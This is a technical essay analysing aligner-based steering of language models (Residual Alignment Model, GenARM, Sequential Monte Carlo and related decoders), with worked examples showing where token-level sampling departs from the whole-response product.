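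The exact loss avoids this defect because its push on each response is the difference between the response's probability under T and its current probability under the product. The push stops once the two agree and reverses if the product overshoots. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains that maximum-likelihood training takes its negative examples from the model being trained, here the product. The Residual Alignment Model takes them from M or from a fixed list of rejected answers. This takes much less computation, but the loss then keeps pushing those responses down however rare they have become.

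Such training needs small steps and an early stop to stay stable, because the loss alone does not keep it stable. In preliminary trials on UltraChat, a dataset of synthetic conversations, *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* tried four learning rates and one to three passes over the data. A single pass generally worked best for every method. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO did best with a learning rate of 0.000001. The aligner did best with a fifth of that, which the paper attributes to the aligner's "gradient ascent term".

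### What the reported insensitivity to α suggests

The paper describes aligners trained for Llama 3.1 (8B) and Qwen 2.5 (14B) with values of α from 0.00001 to 0.1. It reports win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. The win rates hardly changed across this range of α, with a standard deviation that averaged 1.07 percentage points for Llama and 1.33 for Qwen. The paper presents this as convenient because users don't need to search for the best value.

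Another possible explanation is that the negative term contributes little to training. At α = 0.00001, it has one hundred-thousandth of the weight of the positive term, and in a single pass at a low learning rate it can hardly have any effect. If results at α = 0.1 are about the same, the negative term may have little effect there too. The aligner would then be close to an ordinary small model, lightly fine-tuned on the chosen answers. The ablation can't confirm this inference because it doesn't include a run at α = 0, which would test it directly. With 300 test prompts, a real effect of a point or two would also be hard to see. The main comparisons include small fine-tuned models, but these write answers by themselves rather than being multiplied with M.

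One detail of the *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* software fits the inference that the aligner behaves like a second language model. For aligners with fewer than 7 billion parameters, the software uses the aligner only at tokens where KL(M ‖ Q) is at most 0.1 and samples from M alone elsewhere. It treats a larger divergence as a sign that the aligner has degraded. But a correct importance weight need not resemble M. If A, B and C were three tokens, the ideal aligner would have a divergence of 0.72, and the check would discard it. Even if M needed no correction, the ideal aligner would be uniform, and its divergence of 0.20 would still exceed the limit.

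The other detail is that the preference experiment first gives M itself supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, before any aligner is involved. If that worked perfectly, M would equal T, the importance weight would be 1 everywhere and the aligner would have nothing to add. An aligner that also imitates the chosen answers would then only sharpen M, as a copy of M does. So although the aligner raises win rates in this experiment, it probably doesn't do so by matching the distribution of chosen answers more closely. The gain may come from sharpening, or from the small push away from the rejected answers, which moves the product past T towards text that people like better than the average chosen answer.

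The rejected answers are also not samples from M, because Anthropic-HH dates from 2022, before Llama 3.1 or Qwen 2.5 existed. If R is the distribution of rejected answers, then even the exact loss, with R in place of M, would lead to an aligner proportional to T/R. The product M · T/R equals T only if R equals M.

Suppose a third model G wrote both answers in every pair, and let p be the share of comparisons a given answer wins. The chosen distribution T is then proportional to G · p, and the rejected distribution R to G · (1 − p). G cancels in the ratio T/R, which leaves p/(1 − p), the answer's odds of winning. An aligner that learned this ratio would contain only preference information and could be used with any M. The difference T − αR is proportional to G · (p − α(1 − p)), which still depends on G, so the aligner partly imitates whichever model wrote the dataset.

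### Losses that do aim at the ratio

A classifier can learn the importance weight directly. Deng and colleagues multiplied a frozen language model's probability for a text by exp(−E), where E is an energy that a second network computes from the whole text. They trained this network to distinguish human text from text the language model had written. Given equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier assigns a text odds of T/M of being human. In the example, it should assign response A a probability of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or one third, of coming from T. That is odds of 0.5, which equals A's importance weight. Deng and colleagues prove that the combined model matches the data distribution at the optimum, provided that the two distributions cover the same texts and the network is flexible enough. The loss can't fall below zero, and a text's effect on training shrinks as the classifier becomes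 more confident in the correct label.

Gaining this accuracy slows generation, because the energy applies to a finished text and the software has to write several candidates in full before choosing among them. The Residual Alignment Model uses an autoregressive aligner to avoid that wait.

As a baseline, Deng and colleagues also trained a version with a second language model in place of the energy. It multiplies next-token probabilities and rescales at every token, just as in steering. It can learn by exact maximum likelihood because the normaliser for one token has only about 50,000 terms in their case, whereas one for all 40-token continuations would have about 10^188. Anyone who plans to steer token by token could train an aligner the same way, without the Jensen step or α. The frozen model would have to process every training text, but for supervised data that should take no more compute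 than having M write a response to every prompt, which the Residual Alignment Model already requires.

### GenARM's preference loss

GenARM starts from rewards and never mentions T/M. Xu and colleagues define the reward of a response as the log-probability that the aligner gives it, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. They call such an aligner an autoregressive reward model. For a pair with chosen answer y₁ and rejected answer y₂, the loss is

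−log σ( β_r · log Q(y₁ | x) − β_r · log Q(y₂ | x) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

This is the usual loss for training a reward model under the Bradley–Terry assumption, with β_r · log Q in place of the reward, where the constant β_r sets the scale. The aligner trains on ordinary preference pairs and takes about as long to train as a conventional reward model. When both had 7 billion parameters and used the same dataset, training took 12,162 seconds for the aligner and 11,722 for the reward model.

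To see what the aligner converges to, suppose people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with true rewards r, and that there are enough comparisons to connect all the responses. The loss is smallest when the predicted preference probabilities equal the real ones. Those depend only on differences in reward, so β_r · log Q must equal r plus a constant that is the same for all responses to the prompt. Since Q's probabilities add up to one, the constant is fixed, and

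Q(y | x) = exp( r(x, y) / β_r ) / (sum of exp( r(x, z) / β_r ) over all responses z)

The aligner is the exponentiated reward, rescaled. That is exactly the factor by which the standard target of preference training differs from M.

In the example, T is the standard target at β = 1 if the rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1.204 and 1.386. People with these rewards prefer B to A 76.9% of the time, C to A 80% and C to B 54.5%. The only aligner that fits these percentages with β_r = 1 is (0.12, 0.40, 0.48), which is again the importance weight. This optimum does not depend on how often each response appears in the comparisons, so it does not depend on which model generated the dataset.

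DPO's loss is the same except that it uses log(P/M) instead of log Q, where M is the reference model. DPO therefore trains P toward the finished model, M · exp(r/β) rescaled, whereas GenARM leaves out the reference and so trains Q toward the correction alone. A small DPO-tuned model would make a flawed aligner because its probabilities include those of the small base model it started from. Dividing its probabilities by the base model's gives a usable factor, and proxy-tuning uses this ratio of tuned to untuned probabilities.

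The missing reference also makes the start of training harder. Every token adds a negative number to the sum, so longer answers start with lower rewards. For a chosen answer of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 50, with an average log-probability of −1 per token and β_r = 0.05, the untrained aligner assigns a probability of only 8% to people preferring the chosen answer. DPO would start at 50%, because the tuned model and its reference are still identical. Some of GenARM's early training must therefore go into correcting this initial bias against long answers.

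### The scale β_r and the guidance weight

If the aligner is at its optimum, steering with guidance weight w multiplies M by exp(w · r/β_r), which gives the standard target with β = β_r/w. Xu and colleagues used β_r = 0.05 and w = 1 in their main preference experiment. In theory, this corresponds to β = 0.05, which very strongly favours high-reward responses. In the three-response example, it would give C a probability of 0.93, B 0.07 and A almost zero. Lowering the guidance weight to 0.05 would make β equal to 1 and give T again.

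Trained aligners fall well short of this. At β_r = 0.05, a one-point difference in reward between two answers requires a log-probability gap of 20, or about 0.16 per token over 128 tokens, and one pass over the data will not fully produce every such gap. The theoretical β is therefore a poor guide to how strong a trained aligner's effect will be, and users have to tune the weight by looking at the output.

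### The expressiveness theorem

Requiring the reward to be a log-probability restricts its values but not the preferences it can express. A log-probability is never positive, and the probabilities of all responses must add up to one, so raising the reward of one response lowers that of others. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues showed that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences between answers and the same standard target. Xu and colleagues prove that every reward function is equivalent to the log-probability of exactly one distribution.

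The proof takes any reward r and subtracts the logarithm of the sum of exp(r) over all responses to the prompt:

r̂(x, y) = r(x, y) − log( sum of exp( r(x, z) ) over z )

The subtracted amount doesn't depend on y, so r̂ is equivalent to r. exp(r̂) sums to one over all responses, so r̂ is a log-probability. To see that it is unique, suppose log Q₁ and log Q₂ are equivalent. Then Q₂ = Q₁ · exp(f(x)) for some function f of the prompt. Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)), so f is zero and the two distributions are the same. A corollary extends the result to β · log Q for any positive β.

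The sum in the proof must be finite, which is ensured by a cap on response length, and every real system has one. A more practical limit is that the theorem concerns what an aligner can represent, and training may find something else. If people are indifferent between all responses, the representing distribution is uniform over every string of tokens, including gibberish. Xu and colleagues start training from a fluent language model, and the preference pairs contain only more or less fluent answers, so nothing in the loss pushes the aligner to make gibberish as likely as it is in that distribution. A trained aligner therefore probably keeps much of the language model it started from, and the product sharpens M somewhat, as with the Residual Alignment Model. For GenARM this would be a by-product of how training starts, since the loss itself has the right optimum.

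The theorem guarantees that some aligner makes the product equal to the target over whole responses, but GenARM's software rescales the probabilities at every token. *PoEM* (2026), which combines several tuned models by a similar rule, treats token-by-token rescaling as an approximation that is exact only in special cases, such as when the normalisers don't depend on the text generated so far.

### Data, and dependence on the proposal model

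| | Residual Alignment Model, supervised data | Residual Alignment Model, preference data | GenARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Good answers, plus one set of responses from M | Chosen and rejected answers | Chosen and rejected answers |
| Use of M in training | Generates responses once | None | None |
| Optimum of the loss | T − αM, where positive | T − αR, where positive | exp(r/β_r) |
| Minimum on real data | None for α above 0 | None for α above 0 | Never below zero |

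The Residual Alignment Model's main advantage is that it can learn from supervised data. Many organisations have good answers but no rankings, and GenARM cannot train on good answers unless each is paired with a worse one.

On preference data, both methods train the aligner without M, and the resulting aligner is supposed to work with different proposal models. This follows for GenARM because the standard target is M shifted towards higher reward, so the same factor exp(r/β) is correct for every M. An importance weight, however, is specific to one M. Suppose a developer replaces M in the example with a better model that already matches T. The old aligner, (0.12, 0.40, 0.48), would push the product past the target, to (0.108, 0.602, 0.289). *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* nevertheless reports that one aligner raised win rates for both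 a supervised and a DPO-tuned version of M. This is hard to explain if the target distribution is fixed, and easier to explain if the aligner supplies a general shift towards preferred text.

A later method, *Universal Reasoner* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2025), gives up training the aligner independently of M. It adopts GenARM's theorem but replaces the preference pairs with tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. For each problem, the method samples a group of solutions from the product of M and the aligner, and the program scores them. Reinforcement learning then adjusts only the aligner, so that solutions scoring above the group's average become more probable. The negative examples thus come from the product, as exact maximum likelihood would require. The paper says that M cancels out of the update, leaving the ratio of the new aligner's probabilities to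 the old one's. But this leaves out the normaliser at each token, which depends on both models and changes whenever the aligner does.

Kim and colleagues compared the aligner's summed log-probabilities for right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Right solutions scored higher, and the gap widened with training, as expected if the aligner were learning the reward.

A 1.5-billion-parameter aligner was trained alongside a 3-billion-parameter M, then used to steer a 14-billion-parameter model. For whole responses, exp(r/β) would be the right factor for both M and the larger model. For single tokens, the right factor depends on how good the rest of the solution is likely to be after each token. It can therefore differ between the two models, since the 14-billion-parameter model may well complete a solution that M would get wrong.

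## Rescaling at each token or over the whole response

The Residual Alignment Model and GenARM both derive their training losses from a product over whole responses, but their software samples from a different distribution, a product rescaled at every token. Under the whole-response product, the probability of a next token depends on what M is likely to write after it, which the token-level product leaves out.

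### The exact next-token rule

The sequence-level product gives a response y the probability

P(y | x) = M(y | x) · Q(y | x) / Z(x)

where the single normaliser Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses. This also fixes a probability for each next token. Let s be the text so far and v a candidate token. The probability of v is the total probability of all responses that begin with sv, divided by the total for all responses that begin with s. Z(x) and the factors for the tokens already in s appear in both totals and cancel, leaving

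P(v | s) = M(v | s) · Q(v | s) · V(sv) / V(s)

V(s) = sum over all endings z of M(z | s) · Q(z | s)

V(s) is the average probability that the aligner assigns to the rest of the text when M generates it. V is 1 for a finished response. The token-level product leaves out V(sv) and divides by Z(s), the sum of M · Q over the vocabulary. With a guidance weight w, Q^w replaces Q throughout.

Hinton describes experts that redraw until they agree. In those terms, V(s) is also the probability that M and Q would write exactly the same thing if each wrote the rest of the text independently. It can be low because the two models favour different endings, or because both spread their probability over many endings.

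V satisfies the recursion V(s) = sum over v of M(v | s) · Q(v | s) · V(sv), so in principle a program could compute it by working backwards from the ends of all responses. This is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible sequences for the next ten tokens alone.

### A two-step example

Suppose every response has two tokens, first A or B and then C or D. Both models give A and B a probability of 0.5 each. After A, both give C 0.9 and D 0.1. After B, M still gives C 0.9 and D 0.1, but Q gives C 0.1 and D 0.9.

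| Response | M | Q | M · Q | Sequence-level product | Token-level product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.81 | 0.494 |
| A D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B C | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.250 |
| B D | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.250 |

V(A) is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82, and V(B) is 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.18. The sequence-level product therefore begins with A 82% of the time. The token-level product begins with A only half the time, because the models' first-token probabilities don't reflect their conflict after B. After B, C and D each have a product of 0.09, which rescaling turns into 0.5, so the rescaled probabilities don't show how poorly the two models agree there.

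A response's sequence-level probability divided by its token-level probability is proportional to the product of the normalisers Z(s) at each of its tokens. That product is 0.5 · 0.82 = 0.41 for responses that begin with A and 0.5 · 0.18 = 0.09 for those that begin with B. The token-level product therefore gives too much probability to responses containing steps where the two models' predictions overlap little. This error can become very large in long texts. If one response's normalisers are 10% lower than another's at each of 100 tokens, the token-level product overstates its relative probability by a factor of about 38,000.

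### The proposition that equates the two products

*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* states in Proposition 2.1 that the two products are the same. Its method relies on this result to decode token by token instead of waiting for complete candidates.

The proof starts from the sequence-level normaliser, a sum over all responses of a product over positions. It then invokes the distributive property to move the sum inside the product, in equation 13:

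sum over all responses of ∏ M(yₗ | …) · Q(yₗ | …) = ∏ ( sum over yₗ of M(yₗ | …) · Q(yₗ | …) )

This is valid when each factor depends only on its own token, as in ac + ad + bc + bd = (a + b)(c + d). In a language model, the factor for the second token also depends on the first. The left-hand side is then a single number for each prompt (0.25 in the example), while the right-hand side is 0.41 if the first token is A and 0.09 if it is B.

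The formula in the proposition still defines a proper distribution that software can sample from. But the paper derives its loss from a different distribution, so even with a perfectly trained aligner, the tokens sampled at decoding time would not follow the target distribution.

The two products are equal exactly when, at every point in the text, V(sv) is the same for every token v that both models allow. This holds for one-token answers, and also when all responses have the same length and each normaliser depends only on the position, not on the earlier tokens. Ordinary text meets neither condition. When lengths vary, the products differ even if the aligner gives every token the same probability. The token-level product is then M, while the sequence-level product heavily favours short answers because it divides a response's probability by the vocabulary size once for each extra token.

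### Any target is still within reach

Generating one token at a time does not in itself limit what the product can express. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, prove that next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over finite texts. The next-token probability is the total probability of texts that begin with sv, divided by the total for texts that begin with s. So for any target T that M supports, an aligner with

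Q(v | s) proportional to T(v | s) / M(v | s)

at every s makes the token-level product equal to T. In the two-step example, matching the sequence-level product takes only one change to the aligner: its first-token probabilities must become (0.82, 0.18) instead of (0.5, 0.5). In general, the new aligner is proportional to Q(v | s) · V(sv), so it has the look-ahead built in.

The failure therefore comes from a mismatch between training on whole sequences and decoding token by token. Maximum-likelihood training on the token-level product, which Deng and colleagues used for their baseline, would remove the mismatch. But V depends on the proposal model M, so an aligner can be exact at the token level for only one proposal model.

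### GenARM's guarantee and GenARM's sampler

Xu and colleagues write the whole-response formula, remark that it resembles decoding from several language models, and adopt the per-token rule from earlier work on such decoding. They never claim that the two products are equal, and they put a tilde over the symbol for the sampler's distribution to show that it is different. Their expressiveness theorem covers only whole responses, so it doesn't guarantee that the sampler can reach the target with the same aligner.

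GenARM does give a reason to expect the token rewards to account for later tokens. It interprets them as an advantage function, which measures how much a choice improves future returns. This is partly right. At the optimum of GenARM's loss, Q(v | s) is the share of the total exponentiated reward for responses beginning with s that belongs to those beginning with sv. But this share counts every possible ending equally, including gibberish, whereas the target weights each ending by how likely M is to write it.

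A small example shows how much that can matter. Suppose the vocabulary has ten words and an end token, responses have one to three words, and people have no preference among the responses. There are 1,110 possible responses, and the optimal aligner gives each the same probability. The sequence-level product is then M unchanged, as it should be. But after the first word, only one of the 111 possible continuations is to stop, so the aligner gives the end token a probability of 1/111 and each second word 11/111. If M would stop there half the time and otherwise choose evenly among the ten words, the token-level product stops only 8% of the time. With a real vocabulary and a high length limit, it would almost never stop before the limit.

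Trained aligners avoid this because they stay close to the fluent language model they started from. GenARM therefore works in practice partly because its aligner does not reach the solution its theorem describes.

### Physicists who are also authors

Chan and colleagues measured the gap on real text in the GPT-2 experiment where the probabilities following "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" are multiplied. Using beam search, which keeps the 20 best partial texts at each step, they generated 200 completions that scored well under the token-level product. They then scored each finished completion with both the token-level product and the product of the two whole-string probabilities, the latter rescaled over the 200 completions.

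The token-level scores gave relatively too much probability to phrases such as "a great guy" and too little to names such as "Carl Sagan". Chan and colleagues explain that "a" is a likely next word after either prompt, so the token-level product gives it a high probability straight away, even though few of the phrases that begin with it are likely as a whole. The normalisers probably work the same way as in the two-step example. The overlap is large after "Carl", where the next word is fairly certain under both prompts, and smaller after "a", where the probability is spread over many words.

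As a check, they measured the probabilities of the same completions after a prompt that states the intended constraint, "My favorite physicist and author is". These probabilities had a correlation of 0.958 with the sequence-level scores and 0.090 with the token-level scores. The second correlation is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The size of this contrast is specific to the test. Beam search had already selected completions with high token-level scores, which narrows the range of those scores and lowers their correlation. The test also uses whole-string probabilities from the same GPT-2, which favours the sequence-level scores. Still, the two scores use the same model and strings and differ only in their normalisers, so the normalisers alone account for the difference between 0.958 and 0.090.

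Similar distortions appear wherever software enforces a condition on the whole text by adjusting one token at a time. A tokeniser, for instance, splits each string into tokens in one standard way, but a language model also gives some probability to other splits. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) describes a fix that takes little compute: block any token that leads to a nonstandard split and rescale the probabilities of the rest. This removes the unwanted splits, but the paper proves that the resulting probabilities are a "warped approximation" of the correct ones.

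### A ratio of two different policies

*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a related result for guidance by ordinary reward models, which score a text with a single number. The paper first proves that a reward model trained only on complete responses may give any value to an unfinished one, because the loss does not constrain those values. In an extreme case, the reward is zero until the last token, so the language model writes nearly the whole response without guidance.

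Their remedy is to train the reward model on the beginnings of responses as well as on full responses. If people preferred one response to another, its first i tokens are treated as preferred to the other's first i tokens. With unlimited data, the difference between the rewards for two beginnings determines the probability that a response starting with the first is preferred to one starting with the second.

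Rashid and colleagues then consider a sampler that multiplies M's next-token probabilities by the exponentials of these rewards. Under any single distribution, the probability of a next token is the probability of the text up to and including that token divided by the probability of the text before it. They prove that their sampler's probabilities are proportional to a similar ratio, but with the numerator and denominator taken from two different policies (distributions over texts). The numerator comes from the standard target of preference training for texts of i tokens, and the denominator comes from the target for texts of i − 1 tokens.

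The same is true of a product with an aligner. In the two-step example, A has a probability of 50% in the product over one-token texts, but 82% of texts drawn from the product over two-token texts begin with A. The token-level sampler draws its first token from the one-token distribution and doesn't correct for this difference later.

Rashid and colleagues argue that none of these policies is necessarily better than the others, since each reflects a different length. That is hard to accept when people judge finished answers, because the policy for complete responses is then the one that matches their judgements. Their stronger, practical argument is that the exact next-token rule needs sums that grow exponentially with the length of the response, and their sampler avoids them.

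Their results are consistent with both points. They compared their method with ARGS, which applies a complete-response reward model to unfinished text, and with best-of-10, which writes ten full responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. On summaries by GPT-2 Large, their method's average reward over 100 samples was 2.36, against 1.57 for ARGS and 2.2 for best-of-10. On dialogue with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, best-of-10 was well ahead, at 0.17 against −0.88. GPT-4 also judged the dialogue answers, and it preferred their method's answer to that of best-of-10 in 36% of cases and called 11% ties. Judging finished text still had an advantage here, but it took more computation. With Llama 2, best-of-10 added nine times the base model's computation, while their method added about half the base model's computation.

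### Learning to predict the rest of the response

One way to restore the missing look-ahead is to train a network to estimate it. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, call such a network a prefix scorer. For any unfinished text, it predicts the reward that the finished response will earn, on average, if M writes the rest. The sampling rule is

P(v | s) proportional to M(v | s) · exp( λ · prefix score of sv )

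where λ sets the strength of guidance. They give two ways to train the scorer:

- CD-FUDGE has M write complete responses and computes each one's reward. It then trains the scorer, by squared error, to predict that final reward from every point in the response.
- CD-Q trains the scorer to be consistent with itself. The score of an unfinished text should equal the average score after one more token, weighted by M's probabilities, and the score of a finished text should equal its reward. This works on responses from any source, but M must supply next-token probabilities during training.

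If the reward is log Q(y | x), the prefix scorer estimates the average of log Q over M's endings, whereas the exact rule uses the logarithm of the average of Q. The two give similar results in the two-step example. A perfect prefix scorer with λ = 1 would begin with A 85% of the time, compared with 82% for the exact rule and 50% for the token-level product. Averaging logarithms undervalues tokens like B, which usually lead to poor endings but sometimes to excellent ones, so the prefix scorer chooses B slightly too rarely. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the sequence-level one.

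They also use the scorer to choose between blocks of text. The software samples K continuations of a fixed number of tokens from M, keeps the one with the highest score and repeats. In their experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, this method needed up to ten times fewer candidates to reach the same reward as best-of-K over complete responses. A user can also see the first block before the response is complete. Like best-of-K, the method isn't designed to sample from the exact target.

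A prefix scorer is specific to M in principle, because it predicts how M will continue, but Mudgal and colleagues report that theirs improved a base model it had not seen in training. Rashid and colleagues consider the dependence a real limit on portability, and the method did poorly in their tests. On the GPT-2 summaries, CD-FUDGE had an average reward of 0.32, barely above the −0.11 without guidance and far below the 1.57 of ARGS, which has no guarantee for unfinished text. A better target for the scorer therefore does not guarantee better output, because the software relies on the scorer's estimates at every token.

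### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the token-level product without a learned predictor. The software writes several responses in parallel and uses the normalisers to decide which ones to continue. Each partial response is a particle and carries a weight, which starts at 1. For the product of M and Q, the procedure that Chan and colleagues use works as follows:

1. For each particle, compute the two models' next-token probabilities and draw a token from the token-level product.
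2. Multiply the particle's weight by the normaliser Z(s) from that step.
3. If the weights have become too uneven, draw a new set of particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to weight, and give them all equal weights. Promising texts get copied and unpromising ones disappear.
4. Repeat until every particle has ended, then pick one in proportion to its weight.

The second step restores what the token-level product loses. Of 100 particles in the two-step example, about 50 begin with A and 50 with B. The normaliser at the first token is 0.5 for every particle, so all the weights fall to 0.5. At the second token it is 0.82 after A and 0.18 after B, which reduces the weights to 0.41 and 0.09. This gives A 82% of the total weight.

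The software decides when to resample by computing the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 71, so the 100 unevenly weighted particles are roughly equivalent to 71 equally weighted ones. Chan and colleagues resample when the effective sample size falls below 90% of the number of particles, so their software would resample here.

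As the number of particles grows, the output approaches the sequence-level product. With few particles, it is biased. Resampling keeps the required number manageable. Without it, as Chan and colleagues note, the number needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the distribution the software samples from. A divergence of only 0.05 per token adds up to 10 over 200 tokens, which would require around 22,000 complete responses.

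Resampling may make the set of texts less varied, because copies share the same beginning. *Sampling for Quality* (2026), which applies the method to reward-guided writing, notes that researchers often revise the copies randomly in a way that leaves the target distribution unchanged.

The weights in this procedure reflect a conflict only once the text reaches it. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) adds a learned "twist" function that estimates the final score from the text so far. Its ideal value is the sum, over all endings, of M's probability for the ending times the final score. If that score is the aligner's probability for the whole response, the ideal value is V(s) times the aligner's probability for the text so far. With a perfect twist, every draw would be exact and no particle would need correcting.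 *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) makes the same observation about sampling sentences with a required grammatical structure.

Errors in the twist make the method less efficient but, unlike errors in a prefix scorer, do not change its target. This is because the weights at the last token use the true score instead of the estimate. Zhao and colleagues used the method to draw undesirable outputs from a language model for safety testing, to write reviews with a chosen sentiment and to fill gaps in text.

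### Gains and running costs

Chan and colleagues timed their software on JSON documents, with two prompts given to the same model. The times are in seconds per document.

| Model | One prompt | Token-level product | 10 particles | 25 particles | 75 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.33 | 1.93 | 4.62 | 8.62 | 19.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.27 | 2.19 | 4.86 | 9.14 | 26.24 |

Sampling with ten particles took a little over twice as long as the token-level product and 14 to 18 times as long as the model with one prompt. Two model runs per token should only about double the time, so much of even the token-level product's running time probably comes from the software. A small aligner would also run faster than a second copy of the main model. The delay before a user sees any text is harder to avoid, because later resampling can discard the text a particle has generated so far.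 The Residual Alignment Model's decoder was meant to remove this delay.

The measured gains are modest. When Phi-4 sorted words, accuracy was 26.2% with the token-level product and 28.5% with ten particles, and the 95% intervals overlap slightly. More convincingly, closer approximations of the sequence-level distribution mostly went with higher accuracy for products, although the relationship was weak and mostly negative for averages.

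These gains may not carry over to steering. Chan and colleagues gave each model an exponent of one half in these tests, so if the two models were identical, the normaliser would be 1 everywhere and the correction would have no effect. In the steering rule at w = 1, the normaliser also falls wherever both models are uncertain, even if they agree, so exact sampling favours short, predictable answers.

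Suppose the aligner is a copy of M, which answers "Yes" 10% of the time and otherwise gives one of a hundred equally likely detailed answers, all beginning with "Here". The sequence-level product raises the probability of "Yes" from 10% to 55%, because each detailed answer is much less probable than "Yes". The token-level product lowers it to 1%, because "Here" is the more probable first token. If the aligner had learned the right correction for whole responses, the sequence-level product would give the intended result. But trained aligners probably behave partly like the copy, in which case sampling exactly from the sequence-level product could make the answers worse.

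## Drawing tokens from two models in practice

Once both models have run, software can draw the next token from the token-level product of their probabilities with one multiplication per vocabulary entry. The Residual Alignment Model uses a longer procedure, which *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* calls Proposing-Aligning-Reducing Sampling. In theory, this procedure samples from the same distribution, but a shortcut in the implementation and a check on the aligner change that distribution.

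### Propose, align, reduce

For each token of the reply, the software does three things:

1. It draws n candidate tokens independently from M by nucleus sampling.
2. It gives each candidate v the weight Q(v | s) / Z(s).
3. It divides the weights by their total and draws one candidate with the resulting probabilities.

Z(s) is the same for every candidate, so it cancels in the last step and the software never has to compute it.

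M's probabilities affect the result through how often each token appears among the candidates, not through the weights. In the request for help with moving house, M gives "No", "Sure" and "Maybe" the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and Q gives them (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). If ten draws from M produce "No" six times, "Sure" three times and "Maybe" once, the total weights are proportional to 6 · 0.1, 3 · 0.6 and 1 · 0.3. These rescale to (0.222, 0.667, 0.111), which is exactly the token-level product.

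Real draws rarely match M's proportions this closely, and with few candidates the result is biased towards M. With one candidate, the aligner has no influence and "No" has a probability of 0.6. That probability falls to 0.301 with five candidates and 0.238 with twenty, and it approaches 0.222 as the number of candidates grows.

The paper's reason for this procedure is that it avoids estimating the normaliser. Estimating it is difficult for whole responses, but for a single token the normaliser is only a sum over the vocabulary. Drawing directly from the product is exact and needs no choice of n. Sampling proposals from M would be useful if M's owner returned sampled tokens but no probabilities, although the software would then have to request n samples for every token of the reply.

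Nucleus sampling further limits the aligner's influence. The experiments used a top-p of 0.95 for M, so the aligner can affect the choice only among the tokens that make up the top 95% of M's probability. In the example, all three tokens remain candidates. If M's probabilities were (0.96, 0.03, 0.01), "No" would be the only candidate and no aligner could change the outcome. The paper counts this as a benefit, because a small model then can't push the text towards something implausible under M. But it also makes M's confident mistakes impossible to correct, whereas sampling from the full product only makes this hard.

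### A guidance weight hidden in the temperatures

The paper has no explicit guidance weight, but it sets separate temperatures for the two models, and these have the same effect. With temperature t_M for the proposal model and t_Q for the aligner, the counted version of the sampler approaches

M^(1/t_M) · Q^(1/t_Q), rescaled,

within M's nucleus. That is the steering rule with a guidance weight of t_M / t_Q, followed by an overall temperature of t_M.

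The implied weight varies considerably between tests. For Llama, it was 0.71 on general instructions (temperatures of 0.5 for M and 0.7 for the aligner) and 2.33 on harmlessness (0.7 and 0.3). The fine-tuned Llama without an aligner ran at 0.3 on the harmlessness test, so the two systems differed in temperature as well as in whether they used an aligner.

### The masking shortcut

Appendix C of the paper explains how to do the last two steps with standard software. It rewrites the normalised weights as a softmax of the aligner's logits over the n proposed tokens. This is correct if the sum has one term per proposal, so that six proposals of "No" contribute six terms. The implementation, however, keeps the logits of the proposed tokens, sets all the others to minus infinity and runs the ordinary softmax. Because the aligner has only one logit for "No", the six proposals count only once.

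The two versions give these probabilities for "No", "Sure" and "Maybe":

| Candidates (n) | Repeats counted | Repeats ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) |
| 2 | (0.441, 0.439, 0.120) | (0.441, 0.439, 0.120) |
| 5 | (0.301, 0.577, 0.122) | (0.204, 0.632, 0.164) |
| 20 | (0.238, 0.648, 0.114) | (0.105, 0.631, 0.264) |
| No limit | (0.222, 0.667, 0.111) | (0.100, 0.600, 0.300) |

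When n is large, every token in M's nucleus gets onto the shortlist, and the choice among them depends only on Q. It no longer matters that M gives "Sure" three times the probability of "Maybe". When n is small, M's probabilities still have some effect, because a token with low probability under M often misses the shortlist. The paper's lists of sampling settings include temperatures, top-p values and a repetition penalty but not n, so it's unclear how much of M's influence remained in the experiments.

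Adding the logarithm of each token's count to its logit restores the intended procedure. Adding M's log-probability instead of the log count gives the exact product and makes the proposals unnecessary.

The shortcut may suit the aligner that the training loss produces. In the example used to explain that loss, the three responses A, B and C can be treated as single tokens. M is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the target T is (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), and at α = 0.1 the loss leads to an aligner of (0.267, 0.522, 0.211). Multiplying this aligner by M gives a distribution with a divergence from T of 0.133. Letting the aligner choose alone, as the shortcut does, gives a divergence of only 0.003, because the aligner is already close to T. The theoretically correct aligner, (0.12, 0.40, 0.48), would do badly under the shortcut, with a divergence of 0.211, compared with 0.186 for M without any aligner.

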